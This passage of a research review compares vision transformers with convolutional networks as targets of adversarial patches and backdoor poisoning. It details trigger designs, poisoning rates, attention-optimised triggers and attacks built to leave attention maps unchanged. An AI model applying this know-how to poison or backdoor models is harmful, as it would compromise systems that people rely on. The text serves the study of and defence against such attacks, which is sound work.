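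In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defended the older kind of comparison, arguing that each network should be trained in the way that suits it best because a common recipe can favour one architecture. Both positions are reasonable, because they answer different questions. Shao and colleagues' approach suits someone choosing between two published models, who needs to know which is harder to fool as it stands. Bai and colleagues' comparison is the better guide for predicting how transformers will respond to a new kind of attack, since that requires knowing what the architecture contributes.

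In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the one advantage transformers kept was on unusual pictures, where DeiT-S did better by 9.0 percentage points on ImageNet-A. Further tests suggested that the architecture was responsible. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, disputed the general conclusion that transformers cope better with shifted data because of some intrinsic property. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reopened the question of whether Bai and colleagues' finding was correct.

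Fu and colleagues came closest to the situation of a patch trigger. Their attack, published in March 2022, alters a single patch out of 196 as strongly as necessary and leaves the rest of the picture alone. It starts with the patch that receives the most attention from the other tokens in an early-to-middle layer. It then changes the pixels of this patch, $p$, to increase

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)},$$

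where $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The left term rewards a wrong answer and the right one rewards attracting attention. On 2,500 ImageNet pictures, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy 16.31 percentage points below that of ResNet-50. Against PGD with tiny changes to the whole picture, the same DeiT-S had been 18.70 points ahead.

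Which of the two architectures was more robust thus depended on the shape of the disturbance. Fu and colleagues confirmed this with weaker versions of their attack, in which the ranking depended on how many pixels in the patch changed and by how much. Naseer and colleagues had earlier found transformers more robust to adversarial patches, but their patches were universal, computed once for all pictures, and not aimed at attention. *MIMIR* (2023) cites a related result from the period, that attention helps a transformer ignore patches with natural damage. This evidently does not guarantee that a transformer will ignore a patch optimised to stand out.

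### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An argument for expecting transformers to resist backdoors would go like this:

1. Vision transformers are less affected than convolutional networks by certain changes to the picture at test time.
2. A backdoor trigger is a change to the picture at test time.
3. Therefore vision transformers are less affected by backdoor triggers.

No author seems to have set out this argument in this form, but it is the simplest way to get from the 2021 experiments to the belief that transformers were safe. Premise 1 is true only of some changes and some transformers, and part of the difference came from training recipes. Even if premise 1 were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because premise 2 leaves out what happened before the test.

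Robust accuracy measures how an untampered network responds to patterns that its training gave it no reason to associate with the attacker's label. In a poisoned dataset, however, the trigger strongly predicts the label. If every training picture with the square has the label "matchstick", a network lowers its loss by learning to use the square, just as it does by learning to use the shape of a match. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, a later study of backdoors in transformers, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues say that an attack's success depends on how well the model captures the correlation between trigger and target class. Vision transformers are good at capturing correlations in pictures. The square barely affected the answers of Lv and colleagues' DeiT before the attack, but controlled them afterwards.

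The poor transfer of adversarial examples between architectures is also little reason to think transformers are safe from backdoors. An adversarial example made for a ResNet exploits that ResNet's particular weights, which a transformer does not share. Poisoning with a simple patch does not rely on existing weights, although the hidden-trigger attack does.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible: some triggers may work less efficiently on transformers, even though the networks aren't immune. Resistance at test time may reflect which features a network learns readily. If transformers make little use of fine, faint patterns, as Shao and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests, an attacker might need more poisoned pictures or a stronger blend to plant a trigger made of such patterns. Vulnerability could therefore differ between patch triggers and blended ones, and an overall judgment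 of "robustness" would hide that difference.

### Would attention dilute a trigger or amplify it?

The structure of the network gave reasons to expect both resistance and vulnerability. Self-attention might make a transformer resistant because it mixes information from the whole picture at every layer. If all 197 tokens receive equal weight, the nine patches of the matchstick square contribute only 9/197, or 4.6%, of the average that reaches the class token. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which studies backdoors in networks that label every pixel, still mentions the possibility that global interactions between tokens can weaken the signal of a small local trigger, but it reports that ViT and DeiT were clearly susceptible.

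But equal weights are only a starting point, because training adjusts the matrices that attention scores depend on. If each of the nine trigger patches scores about 3 and the other 188 tokens score 0, softmax gives the nine patches about half the total weight, because $9e^{3.04} \approx 188$. Training on poisoned pictures favors any adjustment in this direction.

Dilution also occurs in convolutional networks, which typically average their final feature maps over all positions, yet small patch triggers still worked on them. Transformers add weights that vary with the image, so a patch can have much more influence when it shows the trigger than when it shows grass.

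Lv and colleagues built their attack on this possibility, designing a trigger to draw as much of the model's attention as possible. Fu and colleagues later found support for the underlying idea in untampered networks, where one optimised patch could do disproportionate damage. Whether a trained transformer dilutes a given trigger or concentrates on it depends on the weights it learns, so neither argument could settle the question from the architecture alone. Researchers had to plant backdoors and measure the result.

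### Who tested it first

Three groups investigated backdoor attacks on vision transformers at about the same time, and their claims to be first overlap. Lv and colleagues described their November 2021 paper as the first such investigation, and it was the first of the three papers to become public.

Doan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they submitted their paper to a conference that same month, resubmitted it to another, and made it public in June 2022. Their experiments may therefore be about as old as Lv and colleagues', but they cite that group's paper as the only earlier work they know of on the subject. They claim to present the first defence that uses a characteristic unique to vision transformers. The occlusion studies led them to this defence. They adopted Naseer and colleagues' method of dropping patches and asked how it would affect a backdoored network.

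In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, also published in June 2022, Subramanya and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that these networks are vulnerable. They treated Lv and colleagues' paper as concurrent work, although it had been public for about seven months. They also made a narrower claim about data poisoning with hidden triggers. This claim is easier to defend because Lv and colleagues' attack modifies a finished model, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker can only add pictures to a dataset.

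Lv and colleagues were the first to publish a report of a backdoor in a vision transformer, while the two papers of June 2022 examined what happens when the victim trains on poisoned data. All three groups succeeded in planting backdoors. Subramanya and colleagues later titled their study *Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs for Backdoor attacks?* In the published version, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (2024), they listed "a closer look" at the vulnerability as their contribution.

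## Poisoning experiments that compare the two architectures

Three groups trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on poisoned data and compared how often the backdoor works. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned networks on small datasets. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned a tiny share of ImageNet and retrained only the last layer of each network. Yuan and colleagues poisoned a tenth of ImageNet and fine-tuned for one pass through the data. All three groups planted working backdoors in transformers, with success rates from 21% to almost 100%. The groups disagree on which architecture is easier to attack.

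| | Doan and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Number of classes | 10, 43 and 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of pictures poisoned | Under 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| Training on the poisoned data | Fine-tuning | Final layer only, ten passes | Fine-tuning, one pass |
| Pictures stamped in the test | Any class | One source class | Any class |
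| Patch trigger, transformers | 95.6–98.5% | 68.7–69.6% | 96.3–98.8% |
| Patch trigger, convolutional networks | 88.6–97.2% | 52.4–63.0% | 91.5–95.7% |
| Whole-picture trigger, transformers | 98.3–99.99% | 29.3–41.8% | 21.2–94.8% |
| Whole-picture trigger, convolutional networks | 99.2–99.99% | 12.8–32.2% | 94.7–99.9% |

Doan's and Subramanya's groups used WaNet's warp as the whole-picture trigger, while Yuan's group used a faintly blended cartoon. The patch-trigger results from Yuan's group cover only squares that start at a corner of the transformer's patch grid.

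### Patch triggers

In Doan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker supplies the training data but cannot change the architecture or the training process. They compared two transformers, ViT and DeiT, with ResNet18, the older Vgg11 and BiT, an enlarged ResNet. They started every network from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than standard ImageNet, because big networks tend to overfit when trained from scratch on a small dataset. They then fine-tuned the networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign collection GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

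When the trigger was a square in the bottom right corner, ViT had the highest attack success rate on every dataset: 98.47% on CIFAR-10, 96.46% on traffic signs and 98.02% on TinyImageNet. The best convolutional network was between one and two percentage points behind on each. On TinyImageNet, DeiT's 95.77% was below ResNet18's 96.16% and BiT's 96.94%. Only Vgg11 was far behind, at 88.57%.

Doan and colleagues conclude that transformers are at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and that patch attacks seem slightly more successful on them. Their results support the first claim well, but the second rests on differences so small that another run might reverse them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, note that success rates often vary widely when researchers repeat an attack, because the result depends on which pictures the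 attacker happens to poison.

Yuan and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference. They pasted white squares onto ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned the official pretrained versions of DeiT and ResNet, in two sizes each. A 16-pixel square that exactly covered one of the transformer's patches succeeded 96.3% of the time on both DeiTs, 91.5% on ResNet-18 and 94.1% on ResNet-50. Squares of 24 and 32 pixels worked better on every network, and still succeeded more often on both DeiTs than on either ResNet. The difference disappeared when the 16-pixel square straddled four patches, so it seems to depend on how a transformer divides the image.

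Subramanya and colleagues found the widest gap between the two architectures. Their attacker picks a source class and a target class, such as mountain bikes and iPods, and wants the model to misclassify as iPods only the mountain bikes that carry the trigger. For each of ten randomly chosen pairs, the researchers added 600 poisoned pictures to ImageNet. They tested the patch trigger, the hidden-trigger attack (whose poisoned pictures carry correct labels and show no trigger) and WaNet's warp.

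Their comparison also includes three less familiar designs. CaiT is a deeper relative of DeiT with extra attention layers at the end that gather information about the class. PatchConv is a convolutional network that pools its final features by attention. ResMLP cuts the picture into patches as a transformer does, but mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

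| Network | Patch | Hidden trigger | Warp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 68.67 | 81.60 | 29.30 | 59.85 |
| ViT-Base | 69.60 | 61.40 | 41.80 | 57.60 |
| VGG16 | 63.00 | 55.00 | 12.80 | 43.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.20 | 41.80 | 26.00 | 41.33 |
| PatchConv | 46.20 | 38.40 | 35.40 | 40.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.40 | 34.80 | 32.22 | 39.80 |
| ResMLP | 27.00 | 23.20 | 27.80 | 26.00 |

The paper's body describes CaiT as slightly less robust than ViT, which is more accurate than the abstract's claim that ViT is the least robust architecture. CaiT has the higher average rate, entirely because of the hidden trigger attack. ViT-Base has the highest rate for the other two attacks, but for the patch it leads CaiT by less than one percentage point.

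These averages hide large differences between class pairs. In the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, the hidden-trigger results range from 32% for can openers to 84% for electric locomotives with ViT-Base, and from 6% to 60% with ResNet-50. Despite this variation, the 27-point gap between the two models' averages is unlikely to be due to the choice of classes, because both were tested on the same ten pairs and ViT-Base had the higher rate in nine and an equal rate in the tenth.

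It is less clear that the architecture causes the difference, because ViT-Base has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50 and, as Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge, each architecture's pretraining may have used its own training strategy and augmentation. Bai and colleagues had raised both problems about earlier comparisons of adversarial robustness. Subramanya and colleagues also tested ViT-Small, which is about as large as ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on 69.0% of stamped pictures with the patch and 56.2% with the hidden trigger, compared with 52.4% and 34.8% for ResNet-50. Size therefore does not explain the transformer's greater vulnerability to patches, but the training recipe still might.

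Convolutional networks also differ considerably from one another. VGG16's patch rate is 10.6 points above ResNet-50's and only 6.6 points below ViT-Base's. If Subramanya and colleagues had tested VGG16 as their only convolutional network, the gap between the two architectures would have looked much smaller.

### Triggers spread over the whole picture

Warps worked almost perfectly on every network that Doan and colleagues fine-tuned. The lowest success rate was 98.27%, for DeiT on traffic signs, and several networks reached 99.99%. These rates are too close to 100% to show which architecture is more vulnerable. However, the warp may have reduced accuracy on clean pictures. On TinyImageNet, the ViT with the warp backdoor classified 77.48% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 86.46% for the one with the patch backdoor. BiT's accuracy was also about five points lower with the warp. Doan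 and colleagues describe the backdoored transformers' clean accuracy as similar to that of untampered ones, which fits the patch results better than these warp results.

In Subramanya and colleagues' experiments, the warp's success rates are well below 100%, and neither architecture is consistently more vulnerable. ViT-Base is the most vulnerable at 41.8%, but CaiT (29.3%) and ViT-Small (27.4%) are less vulnerable than ResNet-50. ResMLP, the most robust network on average, is more vulnerable to the warp than VGG16 and ResNet-18.

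The clearest case of a transformer resisting a trigger comes from Yuan and colleagues. They blended a Hello Kitty picture into the training photographs at 2% or 4% opacity. At 2%, the blend changes a pixel by at most about 5 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would be unlikely to see. In the test they raised the opacity to 20%, which gave a strong signal to any network that had learned even a weak response to the picture.

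| Network | Success, 2% blend in training | Clean accuracy lost | Success, 4% blend in training | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.83% | 10.42 points | 99.22% | 2.80 points |
| ResNet-50 | 94.73% | 6.97 points | 99.89% | 3.31 points |
| DeiT-T | 21.21% | 0.64 points | 91.48% | 0.24 points |
| DeiT-S | 21.64% | 0.85 points | 94.81% | 0.40 points |

At 2%, the ResNets learned the trigger and the DeiTs mostly did not. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that transformers rely less on fine, faint patterns. But doubling the strength of the blend nearly closed the gap, so the DeiTs resist only a narrow range of very faint triggers.

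The 2% attack was not a full success on the ResNets either. ResNet-18 lost more than ten points of clean accuracy, enough for a victim with a sensible accuracy target to reject the model. This is probably because the network could barely distinguish poisoned photographs from clean ones during training and so assigned some clean ones to the target class. At 4%, the attack worked on all four networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point on the DeiTs and about three points on the ResNets. An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy check might well prefer the transformer.

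Yuan and colleagues trained for only one pass, so their experiment does not show whether the DeiTs would have learned the 2% blend with more training. Subramanya and colleagues blended in a similar cartoon and report in their supplement a success rate of 86.0% on ViT-Base with the usual 600 poisoned pictures, averaged over five class pairs. They did not run this attack on a convolutional network, but the result shows that transformers are not generally resistant to blended triggers.

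### Why the success rates differ so much

A patch attack on a transformer succeeded about 98% of the time in one study and 70% in another. The main reason for the difference is probably that the poisoned data could change different parts of the network in the two studies.

Subramanya and colleagues kept everything except the final layer fixed. Let $g(x)$ be the features that the fixed layers compute from a picture. The final layer gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot g(x) + b_c$, and training can adjust only the weights $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. A stamped mountain bike $x'$ can come out as an iPod only if the iPod score exceeds the mountain-bike score:

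$$(w_{\text{iPod}} - w_{\text{bike}})\cdot g(x') + b_{\text{iPod}} - b_{\text{bike}} > 0.$$

For an ordinary mountain bike $x$, the same expression must stay negative, or clean accuracy suffers. The final layer can meet both conditions only if the square changes the features enough that $g(x')$ differs clearly from $g(x)$. The poisoned data cannot make the fixed layers more sensitive to the square, so the experiment measures how strongly features learned from clean pictures already respond to it. When the whole network trains, its earlier layers can learn to detect the square, so a weak initial response matters much less.

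Subramanya and colleagues' supplementary experiments support this explanation. They trained ViT-Small and ResMLP from scratch on data with poisoned patches, using the same number of poisoned pictures and otherwise similar settings. The attack's success rate rose from 69.0% to 98.4% on ViT-Small, close to Doan and colleagues' figures for ViT, and from 27.0% to 89.2% on ResMLP. The gap between the two networks therefore shrank from 42 points to about 9. The comparison is inexact because training from scratch took 50 passes instead of ten and covered five class pairs instead of ten. The experiment also did not include a convolutional network, so it does not show how much of the gap between ViT and ResNet would have remained.

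The researchers also tested directly whether the features reveal the patch, by training a linear classifier on them to tell patched pictures from clean ones. The classifier did best on ViT, which also had a high attack success rate. But classifier accuracy and attack success did not match in every network, and they did not consider the result conclusive.

Subramanya and colleagues probably made the attack easier in this setting by choosing one source class, even though the network then had to learn that the square matters only on mountain bikes. With five source classes instead of one, the success rate fell from 69.6% to 59.0% on ViT-Base and from 27.0% to 21.4% on ResMLP. Saha and colleagues had seen the same pattern in AlexNet. These results suggest that the restriction to one class does not explain Subramanya and colleagues' low success rates.

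The share of poisoned pictures differs even more, by a factor of 200, from 0.05% in Subramanya's study to 10% in Yuan's. These percentages are easy to misread because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 pictures in each. At 0.05%, there are only 600 poisoned pictures, but they make up nearly a third of all pictures with the target label. At 10%, there are about 128,000, roughly a hundred times as many as the target class really has, and anyone who counted the pictures in each class would notice. Yuan and colleagues' 10% experiment is therefore unrealistic for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, though it is a good test of what a network can learn.

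Pretraining also affects the comparisons. Doan and colleagues initialized all their networks in the same way, and their transformers had a small lead. Subramanya and colleagues used models with different training histories and froze most of the weights, so any resulting differences in the features directly affected the success rates. Their large gap is useful to someone who plans to add a new final layer to one of these particular models. Doan and colleagues' result is a better guide for cases where the victim trains more of the network.

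### How many poisoned pictures a transformer needs

Yuan and colleagues also reduced the share of poisoned pictures step by step, using the white square on DeiT-T:

| Share of pictures poisoned | 10% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 96.29% | 95.64% | 95.34% | 94.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Reducing the poisoned share of the training data from 10% to 2% lowered the attack's success rate by about two points. Reducing it further to 1% made the attack fail completely. A researcher who had tested this model only at 1% might have concluded that transformers resist backdoors.

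Backdoor attacks on transformers can succeed with less than 1% of the training pictures poisoned. Yuan and colleagues replaced the white square with a pattern optimised to attract the model's attention and reached a 95.25% success rate with 0.2% poisoned. Subramanya and colleagues' patch attack worked on most stamped pictures with 0.05% poisoned. The number of times the network is trained on a poisoned picture does not explain the difference. Poisoning 1% of ImageNet gives nearly 13,000 such exposures in one pass, while Subramanya and colleagues used 600 poisoned pictures over ten passes, which gives 6,000.

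The trigger may be part of the reason. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, the first version of Subramanya and colleagues' paper, describes their squares as having randomly generated patterns. A plain white square resembles things in ordinary photographs, such as a patch of overcast sky in the top left corner, so it may be harder for a network to use as a reliable sign of the target class.

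The short training probably mattered as well. Wu and colleagues followed the training of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually learned poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. The small square used in BadNets was an exception, which the network learned more slowly but eventually learned well. They suspect that the random alterations applied to pictures during training disturb such a small trigger. They also found that when only 0.1% of the pictures are poisoned, each one affects the weights strongly, but there are too few to dominate the updates. A single pass at a low poisoning rate could therefore end before the backdoor has formed.

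More recent experiments found similar limits. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that a patch attack failed on two pretrained transformers, ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16, at the default poisoning rate of 1%, so the experimenters raised the rate to 10%. Karayalçin and colleagues examined larger ViT-B/16 models that the BackdoorBench team had trained on poisoned data. Attacks generally failed at poisoning rates below 1%, and at 1% some succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time. An attack whose trigger is a smooth, slowly varying pattern never reached a 5% success rate on the available ViT models. The other attacks were often highly effective. The 33 backdoored models used for the study's averaged results all had success rates of at least 90%, with a mean of 97.7%.

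These failures are consistent with the idea that transformers need more poisoned data than convolutional networks, but they do not establish it, because Yuan and colleagues tested only DeiT-T, a transformer. A test of the idea would run the same attack on both architectures at the same series of decreasing poisoning rates.

### Which results hold up

Ordinary poisoning worked on vision transformers across these experiments, despite their different designs. The patch, blended and warping attacks needed no adaptation to self-attention, and they usually reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The failures were limited to very faint triggers, low poisoning rates or particular attacks.

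Patch triggers work somewhat better on ViT and DeiT than on ResNets, and the evidence for this is fairly consistent. The difference is between about 0.7 and 5.2 points in Doan's and Yuan's studies, except for DeiT's result on TinyImageNet and Yuan's square trigger that straddles four patches. It is much larger when only the final layer is trained. Transformers are not more vulnerable in general, because which architecture is more vulnerable depends on the trigger and on the convolutional network chosen for comparison.

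Newer comparisons have not consistently ranked one architecture as more robust either. *BadVim* (2024) tested Vim, which processes image patches in sequence with a state-space model instead of attention. It found a small Vim about as robust as a small DeiT and more robust than ResNet18, which implies that DeiT, a transformer, was harder to attack than ResNet18, a convolutional network. *IU* (2026) also reports lower success rates on a ViT than on convolutional networks at equal poisoning rates. However, the attacker computed the nearly invisible trigger with a pretrained convolutional network, which gave the attack an advantage on networks of that kind. The attack still succeeded on 75.4% of images with the ViT when 0.62% of the training data was poisoned.

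Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They found Swin-T about as vulnerable as ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and attributed this to the local processing in both networks' early layers, which can reliably detect a small trigger. The backdoor worked less reliably in ViT-B and DeiT-S. This is the reverse of the usual result for patch triggers in image classification, so even that pattern may not hold for other tasks.

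BackdoorBench is the source best suited to a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four networks, three of them convolutional and the fourth ViT-B/16. But the 2024 paper's analysis of architectures covers only the three convolutional networks. Among these, VGG19-BN was especially vulnerable to patches and generally less vulnerable to warps and other triggers that vary with the picture. VGG16 showed a similar pattern in Subramanya and colleagues' experiments.

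Adding ViT-B/16 to that analysis would show whether transformers need more poisoned images, but it would not isolate the effect of attention. On clean TinyImageNet images, the benchmark's ViT-B/16 is 76.98% accurate and its ResNet is 57.81% accurate. A gap that large probably reflects different pretraining as well as different architectures.

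## What self-attention contributes

Researchers cannot tell what causes a gap in attack success between a ViT and a ResNet just by comparing them, because the two models differ in too many ways. Besides using self-attention, the ViT cuts the picture into patches, predicts the label from a class token and usually has a different training history. Some researchers have therefore changed one thing at a time. They replaced the attention layers, moved the trigger by a few pixels, designed triggers to attract or avoid attention, and altered the activations inside backdoored transformers.

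### Replacing attention with fixed mixing

Self-attention is the only operation in a ViT that moves information between patches, so a network without it needs a substitute. Subramanya and colleagues took ViT-Small and replaced its attention layers with the mixing layers of ResMLP, the attention-free network that had resisted their attacks best. In simplified form, the two kinds of layer compute the new vector for token $i$ as

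$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(x)\, v_j \quad \text{(attention)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, u_j \quad \text{(fixed mixing)}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $v_j$ is the value computed from it. The attention weights $a_{ij}(x)$ depend on the picture $x$, while the weights $m_{ij}$ are ordinary parameters that stay the same for every picture after training. The rest of ViT-Small was unchanged, including the class token and the position vectors, which ResMLP lacks.

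Subramanya and colleagues trained both versions from scratch on clean ImageNet pictures and then attacked them as before, with only the final layer learning from poisoned data:

| | With self-attention | With fixed mixing | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before the attack | 78.19% | 72.65% | 5.54 |
| Success, patch | 69.00% | 54.40% | 14.60 |
| Success, hidden trigger | 56.20% | 37.40% | 18.80 |
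| Success, warp | 27.40% | 20.40% | 7.00 |
| Mean success | 50.86% | 37.40% | 13.46 |

Researchers suggest that fixed weights make it hard for a few trigger tokens to dominate the features. With attention, the weight on those tokens can rise whenever the trigger appears.

The new network is also a worse classifier, and a network with poorer features might respond less to everything, including triggers. The study's other networks give some reason to doubt that this explains the whole fall in attack success. ResNet-18, at 66.73% accuracy, is less accurate than the altered ViT, yet the attacks succeeded slightly more often on it, at 41.33% on average. PatchConv is far more accurate, at 82.13%, and the attacks had an average success rate of 40.00% on it. So accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability across architectures. It could still matter within one architecture, and a more decisive test would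 compare the altered ViT with an attention-based ViT-Small whose training stopped at about 73% accuracy.

The lack of attention does not fully explain ResMLP's resistance either. The patch attack succeeded on 27% of stamped pictures with ResMLP, half its rate on the altered ViT, so most of the gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP remained even without ViT's attention layers. Something else in ResMLP's design or training must contribute.

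The experiment is also limited in scope because most of the network never trained on poisoned data. When all of ResMLP trained on poisoned data, the patch attack reached 89.2%, so a network with no attention can learn a patch backdoor well.

### Where the trigger sits

As described earlier, the DeiTs' greater vulnerability to the 16-pixel white square that Yuan and colleagues used disappeared when the square covered a quarter of each of four patches instead of exactly one patch. The full results show how the move affected each network:

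| Network | Success, aligned | Success, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 96.29% | 91.07% |
| DeiT-Small | 96.30% | 94.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.53% | 92.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08% | 94.58% |

The misaligned square also lowered DeiT-Tiny's accuracy on clean pictures by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the aligned one. Moving the square made almost no difference to the ResNets, which have no patch grid, so it is unlikely that the new position was simply a worse place for a trigger.

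Yuan and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to self-attention, but a simpler explanation lies one step earlier, where the network turns patches into tokens. Let $s$ be the trigger pixels in a patch, $r$ the remaining pixels, and $q$ the patch's position vector. The token is then

$$u = E_s s + E_r r + q,$$

where $E_s$ and $E_r$ are the parts of the learned matrix that apply to the two groups of pixels. If the square covers the whole patch, there are no remaining pixels, and the token is identical in every stamped picture. If it covers a quarter of the patch, the other 192 of 256 pixels come from the photograph and the token varies. A constant token is an easier signal to learn. ResMLP cuts pictures into patches in the same way, so this account predicts an alignment effect there too, which would be a simple way to separate patches from attention.

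*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) also reports that the trigger's position matters. The paper describes an attack that changes a small number of a finished model's weights. A compact trigger succeeded 89.6% of the time in one place and 94.7% in another, while a trigger spread over separately chosen patches succeeded 99.9% of the time. The method chooses patches by how strongly their pixels influence the target class's score, rather than by attention itself.

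Spreading the trigger probably accounts for only part of the 99.9% success rate. When Zheng and colleagues tested the method's components separately on DeiT-Small, replacing a compact trigger with a spread one raised success from 94.69% to 96.84%. The rest of the increase came from optimising the trigger to attract attention. They also state that position makes little difference in convolutional networks, but did not measure this in the comparison.

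In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into a pretrained ViT on ImageNet with a patch-sized trigger at the centre of the picture, then moved the trigger. Across all 196 patch positions, a trigger that replaced the pixels worked 99.30% of the time on average, and a fainter one added to the existing pixels worked 79.76% of the time. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked only where the trigger had been during training, and average success over all positions was about 10%.

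This contrast is surprising, partly because a convolutional network repeats its filters at every position and so might be expected to recognize a moved trigger better. But the two networks differed in size, pretraining and dataset. A follow-up with a pretrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet removed some of these differences and found averages of only 5.04% and 7.52%. But its triggers were smaller than the ViT's and sat in the top left corner during training. That corner was also a poor training position for the ViT, whose faint trigger then worked only in its own row and column.

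Self-attention evidently allows a backdoor to work in many positions, but the same paper shows that this does not happen with every backdoor. An ordinary BadNets patch on the ViT succeeded on 99.93% of ImageNet pictures in its original position, but averaged only 1.17% over all positions, equivalent to working in about two of the 196 patches. The strength of the trigger also matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues made the faint central trigger eight times stronger, its average success rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

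### Triggers designed to attract attention

BadViT, the attack that Yuan and colleagues built on their alignment result, optimises the pixels of one patch before any poisoning takes place. If $A_k^{(l)}$ is the average attention that patch $k$ receives in layer $l$, the trigger $t$ solves

$$\max_t \sum_l A_k^{(l)}(x'),$$

where $x'$ is a picture with $t$ in patch $k$. A single trigger has to do this for many different pictures. The attacker then poisons the training data with it in the usual way.

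A simplified view of one attention layer shows why this should help. If the class token gives a share $a$ of its attention to the trigger patch, it receives

$$z = a\, v_{\text{trigger}} + (1-a)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values of the other tokens. With $a = 0.05$, nearly all of $z$ comes from the photograph, and training has to find a weak common signal among pictures of dogs, bridges and so on. With $a = 0.67$, two thirds of the weight falls on a vector that is much the same in every stamped picture. The later layers then have only to connect that vector with the target class. Real networks also add each token's previous vector to the result, so the photograph never disappears as completely as the formula suggests.

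Attracting attention isn't enough by itself to determine the label. Untampered networks assigned only 0.01% or 0.02% of pictures with the optimised patch to the target class. After one pass of training with 10% of the data poisoned, three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, assigned 100% of them to that class. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Even a version measuring 4 by 4 pixels, a sixteenth of the area of a full patch, succeeded on 99.87% of pictures with DeiT-Tiny.

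These results do not show that the method exploits something convolutional networks lack. The main results table is headed as covering both transformers and CNNs, but all six networks in it are transformers. The 2018 *Trojaning Attack* had already optimised a trigger to strongly activate a chosen neuron in networks without attention. Fitting a trigger to a network's internal workings may work well against either architecture.

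The comparison with a white square has a similar weakness. At a poisoning rate of 1%, where the white square failed, BadViT still reached 100% attack success on DeiT-Tiny. But its optimised patch is a colourful mosaic, which may be easier to learn whether or not it attracts attention. A random mosaic of the same strength would be a better control.

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the network learns the particular pattern. They tested a DeiT-Tiny with the full-strength backdoor on fainter triggers, which they had also optimised to attract attention. None succeeded on more than 0.53% of pictures. The test is not perfect, because the fainter triggers presumably attracted less attention, but it gives no sign that the backdoor responds to conspicuous patterns in general.

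Zheng and colleagues isolated the benefit of attention more directly. They optimized their trigger both to raise the target class's score and to attract attention, and they varied the weight of the second objective. Without the attention objective, the attack on DeiT-Small succeeded 96.84% of the time and clean accuracy was 77.49%. With equal weights, the figures were 99.98% and 79.23%. Adding the attention objective therefore made an already strong attack slightly stronger and preserved more of the model's clean accuracy.

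The attention objective did not always help. When Zheng and colleagues applied it only to the first four of the twelve layers, the attack's success rate was 59.48%, far below the rate without it. The rate passed 99% only when they included all twelve layers. Evidently, a trigger can capture attention early in the network and still fail to control the answer.

### Backdoors that leave attention almost unchanged

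*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) tests whether a backdoor must capture attention to work, using an attack called AIBA that avoids doing so. For each picture, AIBA finds the 24 patches that already receive the most attention and adds a faint pattern there, changing no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. It optimises the pattern only to produce the target class, alternating between updates to the pattern and updates to the network's weights.

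They compared AIBA with five earlier attacks on DeiT-Base. The last column below gives the total change in attention over all patches when the trigger is present, averaged over the test pictures:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet's warp | 93.84% | 0.011 |
| AIBA | 99.97% | 0.078 |
| BadNets patch | 96.03% | 0.091 |
| TrojViT | 98.98% | 0.399 |
| BadViT, faint version | 99.76% | 0.417 |
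| DBIA, from Lv and colleagues | 97.38% | 0.503 |

The two columns show little relation between an attack's success and how much it changed the attention map. The most successful attack barely changed the map, and the one that changed it most ranked fourth in success. The two general-purpose attacks, which do not target attention, also worked on well over 90% of pictures.

AIBA shows that a backdoor attack does not need to move the network's attention to a new place, but it does not show that attention is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues put the trigger where attention was already high so that the trigger would receive enough of it.

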